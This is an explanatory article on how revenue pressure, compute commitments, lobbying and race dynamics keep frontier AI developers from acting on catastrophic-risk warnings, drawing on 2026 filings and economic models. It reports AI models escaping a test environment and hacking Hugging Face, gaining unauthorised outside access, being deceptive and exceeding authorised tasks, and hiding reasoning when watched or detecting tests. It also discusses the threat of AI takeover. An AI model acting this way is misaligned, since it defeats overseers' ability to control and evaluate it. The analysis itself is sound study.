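# Commercial Incentives and Industry Lobbying as Obstacles to Heeding AI Risk Warnings

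## The warnings, the proposals and the companies concerned

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, their own leaders and staff have warned that the technology carries catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility of mass death, very large damage or lasting loss of human control. The same companies earn fast-growing revenue from these models and pay to influence the laws that governments propose in response to the warnings. Critics conclude that the money stops anyone from heeding the warnings, which would mean changing conduct or law because of them, at some sacrifice to those who change. The companies mostly reply that they take the risk seriously, have asked for rules, and would let someone less careful take the lead if they stopped alone.

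### Who has warned, and when

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. Elon Musk has since estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at up to 20%, and Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

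In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Days later 1,171 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun human control, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman did not, but in an interview published the same day he said the industry might have to pace itself, in a way that felt like neither "regulatory capture" nor collusion (The Standard, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*). The letter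 drew broad support partly because its request was modest. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not call for one now.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, went further in early September, resigning with a public post that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". People had left AI companies with similar words before, but this time senior staff still at Anthropic agreed in public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning systems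 far more capable than people. On 12 September Amodei published a long essay calling on developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Altman and Musk quickly agreed and Hassabis backed the effort, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Paul Christiano's warning carries particular weight because he helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. Two months later, in a public lecture in Toronto, he spoke of "a high risk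 of an AI takeover within the next three years", by which he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, not even a US president, could stop them.

In the lecture, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he compared the odds to a coin flip only for the case in which companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He expected the real odds to be lower but still called them exceptionally high, and he said that no such number was based on a quantitative model. His 15% estimate from September took everything into account, so the two figures do not show a rise from 15% to 50%. He had grown more worried, though. Infobae reported in *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) that he had raised his estimate of the probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from a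 half to about two thirds, with low confidence in the data.

Ghaffary notes that people often dismiss these warnings as a way for technology leaders to advertise the power of their products, or to invite rules that favour whoever is already ahead. Urgency also helps safety organisations raise money. The suspicion fits some speakers better than others. An engineer who resigns has no product to promote, and a statement like "we have no plan" does little to advertise one.

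A company's legal disclosures are harder to interpret. When Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing shows that the company knew of the danger, but it proves little about how worried Anthropic is, because companies routinely list every danger their lawyers can think of, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and thought that it played the danger down.

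### What the proposals would cost a developer

Agreeing with a warning costs a company very little, but the proposed remedies differ enormously in cost. A company's support for a cheap remedy is almost no evidence that it would accept an expensive one. The remedies follow in rough order of cost.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Where the cost lies |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Publish rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them | Staff time, and embarrassment if it breaks its own rules |
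| Reporting incidents | Tell an authority when a model causes serious harm or escapes control | Reputation, and evidence that others can use in court |
| Outside testing | Let independent evaluators examine its models | Access to trade secrets, and some delay |
| Liability for harm | Compensate people whom its models injure | Little before an accident, possibly more than the company owns after one |
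| Approval before release | Wait for an official decision on each new model | Sales lost during the wait, and the chance of a refusal |
| A slowdown | Build more capable models later than it could, or not at all | The next generation of products, and market position if rivals carry on |

Liability is hard to place among the proposals because its cost to companies depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Some of its supporters also want no new AI law at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators who rush to regulate a new technology tend to entrench its largest firms, and that courts can deal with AI through the general law of injury and fraud. That approach works best for harms after which the victim can still sue and the defendant can still pay. Anthropic conceded in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic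 AI accident.

In 2026, the US government came close to requiring approval before release. Citing national security, it blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied until officials reversed the orders, The Standard reported.

A slowdown could mean anything from one company delaying one model to an international treaty. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes such a treaty. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. Each state would let the others check its compliance. Companies could keep running their existing models, so they would keep their current business but lose future business from models they could not train. Barnett accepts that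 governments content with less certainty could rely on liability and reporting, with far fewer of these controls. Christiano, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, expects that slowing down in the middle of a rapid advance would be "very costly and painful", in part because companies' security is too poor to stop others from stealing a model they had decided to hold back.

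### The companies, the investors and the lawmakers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude and presents itself as the developer most concerned with safety. In the autumn of 2026, both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Google, through its subsidiary DeepMind, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, build frontier models alongside large advertising businesses, so neither depends on AI sales to survive. Musk's xAI belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run their models, so it gains when they buy more, regardless of which developer succeeds.

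Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm, is the most important investor in the politics of AI. It owns shares in many AI start-ups and spends money on elections. Its interests can differ from those of the largest developers, since a rule that OpenAI could afford to follow might put a young company out of business.

State legislatures, chiefly those of California and New York, passed the first American laws written for frontier models. Congress can pass laws for the whole country and can also bar the states from passing their own. The White House directs the federal agencies, can sign or veto what Congress passes and, as the blocked releases showed, can act on a single model.

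### How a private interest reaches a public decision

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than those who profit from the activity causing it. The sleep that neighbours lose to a bar's late-night music is one example. Catastrophic AI risk would be an extreme case, because a company can lose no more than everything it owns and other people would bear the rest of the harm. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on prevention, even if everyone who works there is decent and well informed.

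Rules are the usual remedy, but the people they would bind try to shape them. Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence law or policy, as when a restaurant chain pays someone to talk city councillors out of a ban on pavement tables. Lobbying is legal, and sometimes useful, since the chain may have relevant knowledge that the councillors lack. But the two sides are rarely equally strong. Dickinson, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, describes how a small group with much to gain organises more easily than a large public in which each person has little at stake. Dickinson worries that big technology firms will write AI rules to suit themselves. The same imbalance helps firms that want no rule, because a few companies bear the cost of a safety law while its benefit is spread thinly over everyone.

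A company can also seek to change who decides through preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules on a subject. For example, if a town bans plastic bags and the state legislature then forbids towns to regulate them, the town's ban lapses. The effect depends largely on whether the state replaces the ban with its own rule or leaves bags unregulated.

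Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public. An example is a taxi commission that takes its members and its information from the taxi companies and, year after year, refuses to license anyone else. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the Harvard scholars who edited a standard volume on the subject, add that the industry must have brought this about by its own "intent and action", as The Regulatory Review reported in 2016. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly on the grounds that capture does not require bribery. It also makes the less familiar point that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose livelihoods AI threatens, would put pressure on such a regulator too.

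The taxi commission is an example of capture that keeps competitors out. In AI policy, people call rules of that kind a regulatory moat. An industry can also press for weaker rules or none, which Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they judge that this second form is now probably much more common than the first. In arguments about AI, people constantly accuse companies of both forms, and often accuse the same company of both.

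### When commercial interest counts as an obstacle

It is easy to point at a company's profits, then at a law that failed, and let the reader join them up. A fair test asks for more. Commercial interest is an obstacle to heeding a warning only if four links hold:

1. Knowledge: the decision-maker knew of the warning.
2. Interest: the decision-maker had an interest in not acting on it.
3. Channel: that interest had a way to affect the decision.
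4. Difference: without the interest, the decision would have gone another way.

The decision-maker may be a chief executive deciding whether to release a model or a governor deciding whether to sign a bill. The warning does not have to be correct, since people can dismiss a mistaken warning for bad reasons. Every company is judged in the same way, by what it said, what it did and what it lost as a result.

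The heads of the AI companies certainly know of the warnings, because they signed or wrote many of them. Lawmakers have less information. Christiano complained in November that companies hold the key information. According to his account, reported by Infobae, three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

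The companies' commercial interest is fairly clear. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors an accident at any developer could set off "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. In an earlier draft of the filing, described by Reuters reporters Wang and Soni, Anthropic also said that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires a continuous run of releases. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. How commercial interest reaches a decision depends on where the decision is made. Inside a company, its influence is direct because the people who answer for revenue also decide on releases. A company may influence a legislature through lobbyists, campaign money or the supply of expert advice.

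Whether the industry changed an official's decision is by far the hardest link to show, because nobody can observe what the official would have decided without the industry. Carpenter and Moss (2013) argue in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that several generations of scholars in their field found that regulators' decisions matched what industry wanted, but few could rule out other explanations. The official may have been representing constituents, or the public and the industry may have wanted the same thing.

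Many scholars once wrongly attributed a regulator's decision to the influence of the industry that benefited from it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, the US regulator of broadcasting, refused to open more of the radio spectrum to new stations. The refusal protected existing broadcasters from competition, and it became a classic example of capture. Moss and Carpenter recount that when Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record, they found no evidence that the broadcasters had applied improper pressure. They also found that every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception.

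Many AI policy decisions are like this. A legislator who votes against a safety bill after meeting company lobbyists may also have read Dickinson and agreed, or may fear losing ground to China. If each of those reasons was enough by itself, the vote would have been the same without the lobbyists, and the difference link fails even though the lobbying was real.

Commercial motives are also hard to separate from other motives inside the companies. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said developers keep building what they fear because of commercial pressure and because they worry that "less responsible" competitors would get there first. Marks was speaking personally, and his account is about as direct as evidence on motive gets. But a company motivated only by the second reason would behave the same way even if it earned nothing.

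Better evidence sometimes turns up. Internal documents may record the commercial reason for a decision, as they later did in other industries. An official may reverse a position after hearing from a company, with no new argument to explain the change. Otherwise similar legislators may vote differently depending on who funded them. A company's decisions are most revealing when it has to choose between caution and revenue.

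## How revenue and investment make safety measures costly

A frontier developer signs contracts to rent computing power years before it knows how much it will sell. It must earn a great deal of money to pay for them, and most of its revenue comes from its newest models, so any safety measure that delays a model costs it money. Outsiders could only guess how much until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which may be under no more pressure than its rivals.

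### What a month of delay costs

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company has committed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, and it owes most of that money whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Another contract, with a SpaceX subsidiary, could cost up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month under this contract once all the capacity arrives in December. However, either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027.

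Reported totals range from $417 billion to $895 billion, largely because they count different things. The lowest figure, in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, leaves out planned and cancellable contracts. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives a New York Times tally that includes them. The highest figure, reported in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, comes from Anthropic's own amended filing.

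| Document | Reported by | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, before publication | Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi | About $450 billion | Cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel |
| Public filing, 26 October | Yeni Şafak | At least $417 billion | Firm commitments since late 2025 to rent chips and servers |
| Public filing, 26 October | Muppidi and Hirsch | Up to $807 billion | All the listed contracts, including those that Anthropic can cancel |
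| Amended filing, 2 November | The Standard | $895.4 billion | Spending commitments under computing agreements |

Anthropic has enough money that releasing one model late would not bankrupt it. On 30 September the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after that date, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share sale on 19 November raised another $81.3 billion.

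Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030. After the first twelve months, the bills rise to an average of roughly $116 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it has to grow substantially just to pay for computers it has already ordered.

That growth depends on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic, in the September draft of its prospectus, described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Older models lose value quickly, partly because prices keep falling. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after a much larger cut by OpenAI in July. Customers can also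 leave easily, since about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage.

OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion. It told investors that growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra and that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's growth slowed in the same period, which thezvi attributed partly to a run of Claude models that users disliked.

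By a rough calculation, delaying a release by one month could have lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $2 billion. Revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, or nearly 14% a month, and the estimate assumes that the delay would have pushed all of that growth back by a month. It may be too high, because older models would have kept some of the growth going, or too low, because customers who switch to a competitor during the wait may not return. Waiting would save Anthropic little, since it owes much of its computing bill either way.

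The cost of delaying a model has risen very fast. Anthropic took in about $190 million a month in the first half of 2025 and about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. A promise to delay a dangerous model cost little when the company made hardly any money. itbb points out in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a personal newsletter, that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month in which it raised $30 billion from investors. The timing does little to show that the investment caused the decision, and Anthropic said it dropped the commitment because rivals would carry on regardless.

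### Who would feel the loss

Shareholders usually punish a company that gives up revenue, but Anthropic has limited their power to do so. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects four of the seven directors, so an outside investor who wants faster releases cannot vote the directors out.

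The founders, however, have their own financial interest. Together they own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and many employees also hold shares. The voting structure protects Anthropic's managers from impatient outsiders, but it doesn't reduce what a delay would cost the managers themselves.

Anthropic's suppliers would also lose from a long slowdown. Google and Amazon sell it computing power, resell its models and own stakes worth more than $100 billion each. Nvidia, Google's parent company and four other technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. If Anthropic grew more slowly, their shares could lose value and they could sell less to it.

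### What Anthropic spends on safety

Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety research. It called the work "resource-intensive", said it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff, and described the returns on safety spending as unclear. The best available figure comes from a separate disclosure in September, which Wang and Soni also reported. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research.

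The 6% figure covers only one week and leaves out the computing power that serves customers. It also excludes salaries, which may be a larger part of the cost of safety work than of training large models. No one knows what the right percentage would be, but 6% is a small share for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%. The direct cost of safety research is probably smaller than the cost of acting on it, which arises when the research finds a problem and someone has to decide whether to hold back a product.

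Anthropic told investors in the public filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. CBS News reported that the company also conceded that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. A company that releases models in a continuous, overlapping series has less time to test each one, unless it hires more testers or automates the tests.

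Anthropic also loses revenue when it enforces its own rules. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Many of the violations may have had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic says it restricts or blocks such customers after investigating them, but it continues to earn money from them during the investigation.

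### A worked example of the externality

The developer bears all the costs described so far. An example with invented numbers is the easiest way to see the harm to everyone else.

A developer can release a model now or spend another month making it safer. Releasing it now earns the developer an extra $2 billion (G) but adds a probability of 0.1% (q) of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion (H). The developer can pay at most $1 trillion (A), which is everything it has. If it cares only about money, it will wait only if

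q × min(H, A) > G

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the developer's ability to pay. The left side comes to 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. That is less than the $2 billion gain, so the developer releases the model.

Society also gains from an early release, because customers get a useful product sooner. Suppose that the total benefit, including the developer's share, is $4 billion (B). Society should wait if

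q × H > B

and here the left side is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. Society should wait, and the developer does not.

With these numbers, the developer waits only if the added probability of disaster exceeds 0.2%, while society should wait at anything above 0.04%. Risks between those two thresholds are profitable for the developer and bad for everyone else. This gap exists because the developer can pay for only part of the disaster. If it could pay for the whole disaster, it would wait at anything above 0.02%, which is more cautious than society needs, because it would bear all the harm and receive only half the benefit.

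A trillion dollars is also a generous estimate of what Anthropic could pay. It is close to the company's market value at the offer price, but the shares would be worth very little if the company had just caused a catastrophe, and victims could not collect the lost value. Anthropic conceded that insurance might not cover the difference.

The example leaves out that an AI company's executives would themselves die in a disaster that killed everyone, which gives them a non-financial reason for caution. It also leaves out that nobody can measure q. An executive who believes that the risk is 0.3% will wait, and one who believes that it is 0.1% will release the model. When the evidence cannot settle which of them is right, a $2 billion gain is a strong temptation to believe the lower number, so commercial interest can decide the matter without anyone choosing money over safety.

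### Whether the market rewards safety

The companies reply that caution is profitable. Anthropic told investors that building trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". This argument has some merit. A bank will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent might misuse them, so a developer with a good safety record should find it easier to win the bank's business. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* makes a similar point about the risk to investors: a safety failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers.

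Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out how far this reward would go in a simplified market. One company, the provider, owns an AI model, and several competing firms pay to use it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes misbehaves, perhaps by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider suffers no direct loss. The players act in a fixed order:

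1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Each player maximises profit and anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solved the game backwards from the last step. The solution is an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own decision.

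Safety training reduces the cost of accidents, but each additional item of training data helps less than the one before. In the model, the avoidable accident cost per unit sold is b/N^β, where b is the size of the problem before any extra training, N is the effective amount of safety data, and β determines how quickly the cost falls as data is added. N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between zero and one because the provider's general data fits a travel agency's needs less well than the agency's own. Each firm adds data until the next item would cost as much as it saves, so it adds none if the provider has already done enough.

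The provider pays for its own training in full but recovers the money only through fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what its customers gain. If it gets half of that gain, ρ is one half, and customers pay a flat subscription and still add some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The customers as a group would be willing to pay for the rest, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee after the provider has chosen how much to collect.

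The customers themselves generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, and competition makes products safer in this part of the market. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its competitors, so some of its added profit comes from them.

Regulation can correct the provider's underinvestment in safety. A legal minimum level of safety for the provider's model, enforced by auditors, never reduces total safety investment. A moderate minimum can even raise the industry's profit as long as customers still add training of their own, but one that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines also increase safety investment but reduce profit. Moving existing liability from customers to the provider changes nothing, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

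Tsoy deliberately excluded catastrophic risk and assumed that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The model also has no release dates, so nobody in it gains by hurrying. It is still useful for judging the companies' reply because it covers the case in which the market should work best, where accidents are ordinary and hurt paying customers who can demand something safer. Even then, the provider may do too little to prevent them. When the harm falls on strangers, no customer pays the provider to prevent it, so its only reasons to do so are fines, liability or conscience.

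The evidence from real markets is weaker. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, but this may not mean that customers reward its emphasis on safety. The Paypers attributes the growth to demand for the Claude models, particularly the programming tool Claude Code, which customers may have bought simply because it writes good code. Anthropic has also said that the returns on safety are unclear, which weakens its claim that the market will reward safety.

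In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the testing, described pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which may be partly true. But if customers had been paying for thorough testing, OpenAI would have had less reason to cut the time so sharply.

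### When developers accepted the cost

In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI twice paused work on its models. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described the second pause and said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

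OpenAI also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it because, according to its safety chief Saachi Jain, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

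These decisions rule out the simplest commercial argument, that companies always put revenue ahead of safety. OpenAI knew of the danger and acted on it even though it stood to lose revenue. At the time, it was raising money and trying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's share sale. Shelving the model also weakened its competitive position. In late October, thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model on the market and would keep the lead at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

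The shelved release is weaker evidence than the pauses. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and a company that cared only about profit might also have held it back. Customers never see a halt in training, so market pressure explains the pauses less well. OpenAI may still have had other selfish reasons for pausing, such as avoiding another embarrassing incident or a government order.

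The Indian Express reported that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The delay protected the public, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but it also protected Anthropic's most valuable property. In the amended filing, the company said it was considering a rule requiring people to review some of its research and development decisions.

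Neither company has published what its delays cost. By the rough estimate above, a one-month delay would cost Anthropic about $2 billion in a quarter's revenue, which it can afford with $131.8 billion in hand. The slowdown Amodei proposed in September would presumably last much longer, and thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone.

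## Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

Developers that admit the danger usually explain their refusal to slow down alone by saying that their rivals may not hold back. This pressure, known as race dynamics, leads each developer to be less cautious. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If the comparison is right, a warning can fail to slow development even when every company believes it. The explanation is also convenient, because it lets a company agree with the warning and change nothing.

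### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how cautious teams would be in a race of this kind. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

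A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity would include the profit it loses by coming second.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stays behind if

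s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its lead, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. This is an equilibrium because neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If two teams have a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5 while the technology and the teams' skill stay the same, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

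The gap is itself a matter of chance, so Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the average risk. With µ set at 1, so that the largest possible advantage in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
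| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility always makes the race more dangerous. More rivals usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

The race is safest when no team knows how capable any of them is. A leader that can see a rival close behind must give up nearly all its caution to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can only choose a level of caution that suits an average race, which is less close. Frontier developers publish test results and sell their models to the public, so they know a good deal about each other. But secrecy is a poor remedy, because teams that hide their work find it harder to trust each other enough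 to reach an agreement.

These percentages depend on strong assumptions and are not forecasts. The most important assumption is that one winner takes everything. If several companies can prosper side by side, a company loses less by coming second, and enmity is lower. Lawfare argues that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its dominance. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, and it leaves out government. Commenters in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised both points and suggested that a team may need some safety work just to make its AI effective. On the other hand, the model leaves out harm to people outside the race. A real developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster, so it may be less careful than the teams in the model.

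### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. The new version allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) recounts. In announcing the change, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, tell the public it was making an adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

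There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If a rival has already released an unguarded model that helps people make biological weapons, a terrorist will use that one, and OpenAI's safeguards will prevent little. The case is much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrollable model adds to the danger from the first. And if every company adopted such a clause, the least careful company could set the standard for all of them.

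Anthropic gave up more than OpenAI when, in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause. OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has released something dangerous, while Anthropic acted on a general expectation that competitors would carry on. Anthropic also blamed a regulatory climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution, according to a Bloomberg report that Quartz cites.

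Competition can also affect a release when no written rule mentions it. 80,000 Hours reports that outside testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell it was being tested about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. 80,000 Hours blames competition, because every week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. That is plausible, but OpenAI may have judged the risk to be small.

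### The offers to slow down together

Anthropic made the first of the 2026 offers in June. Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. They rejected a pause by one company because it would change who leads without giving society time to deliberate. According to Quartz, they wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check one another. They acknowledged that this would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

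The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of 28 July asked for the tools to make such a deal possible. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, soon went further. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that "voluntary slowdowns" would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. This departs from the usual position, because a voluntary slowdown does not have to wait for an agreement.

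Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned AI agents could do. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of research before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

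1. Each developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

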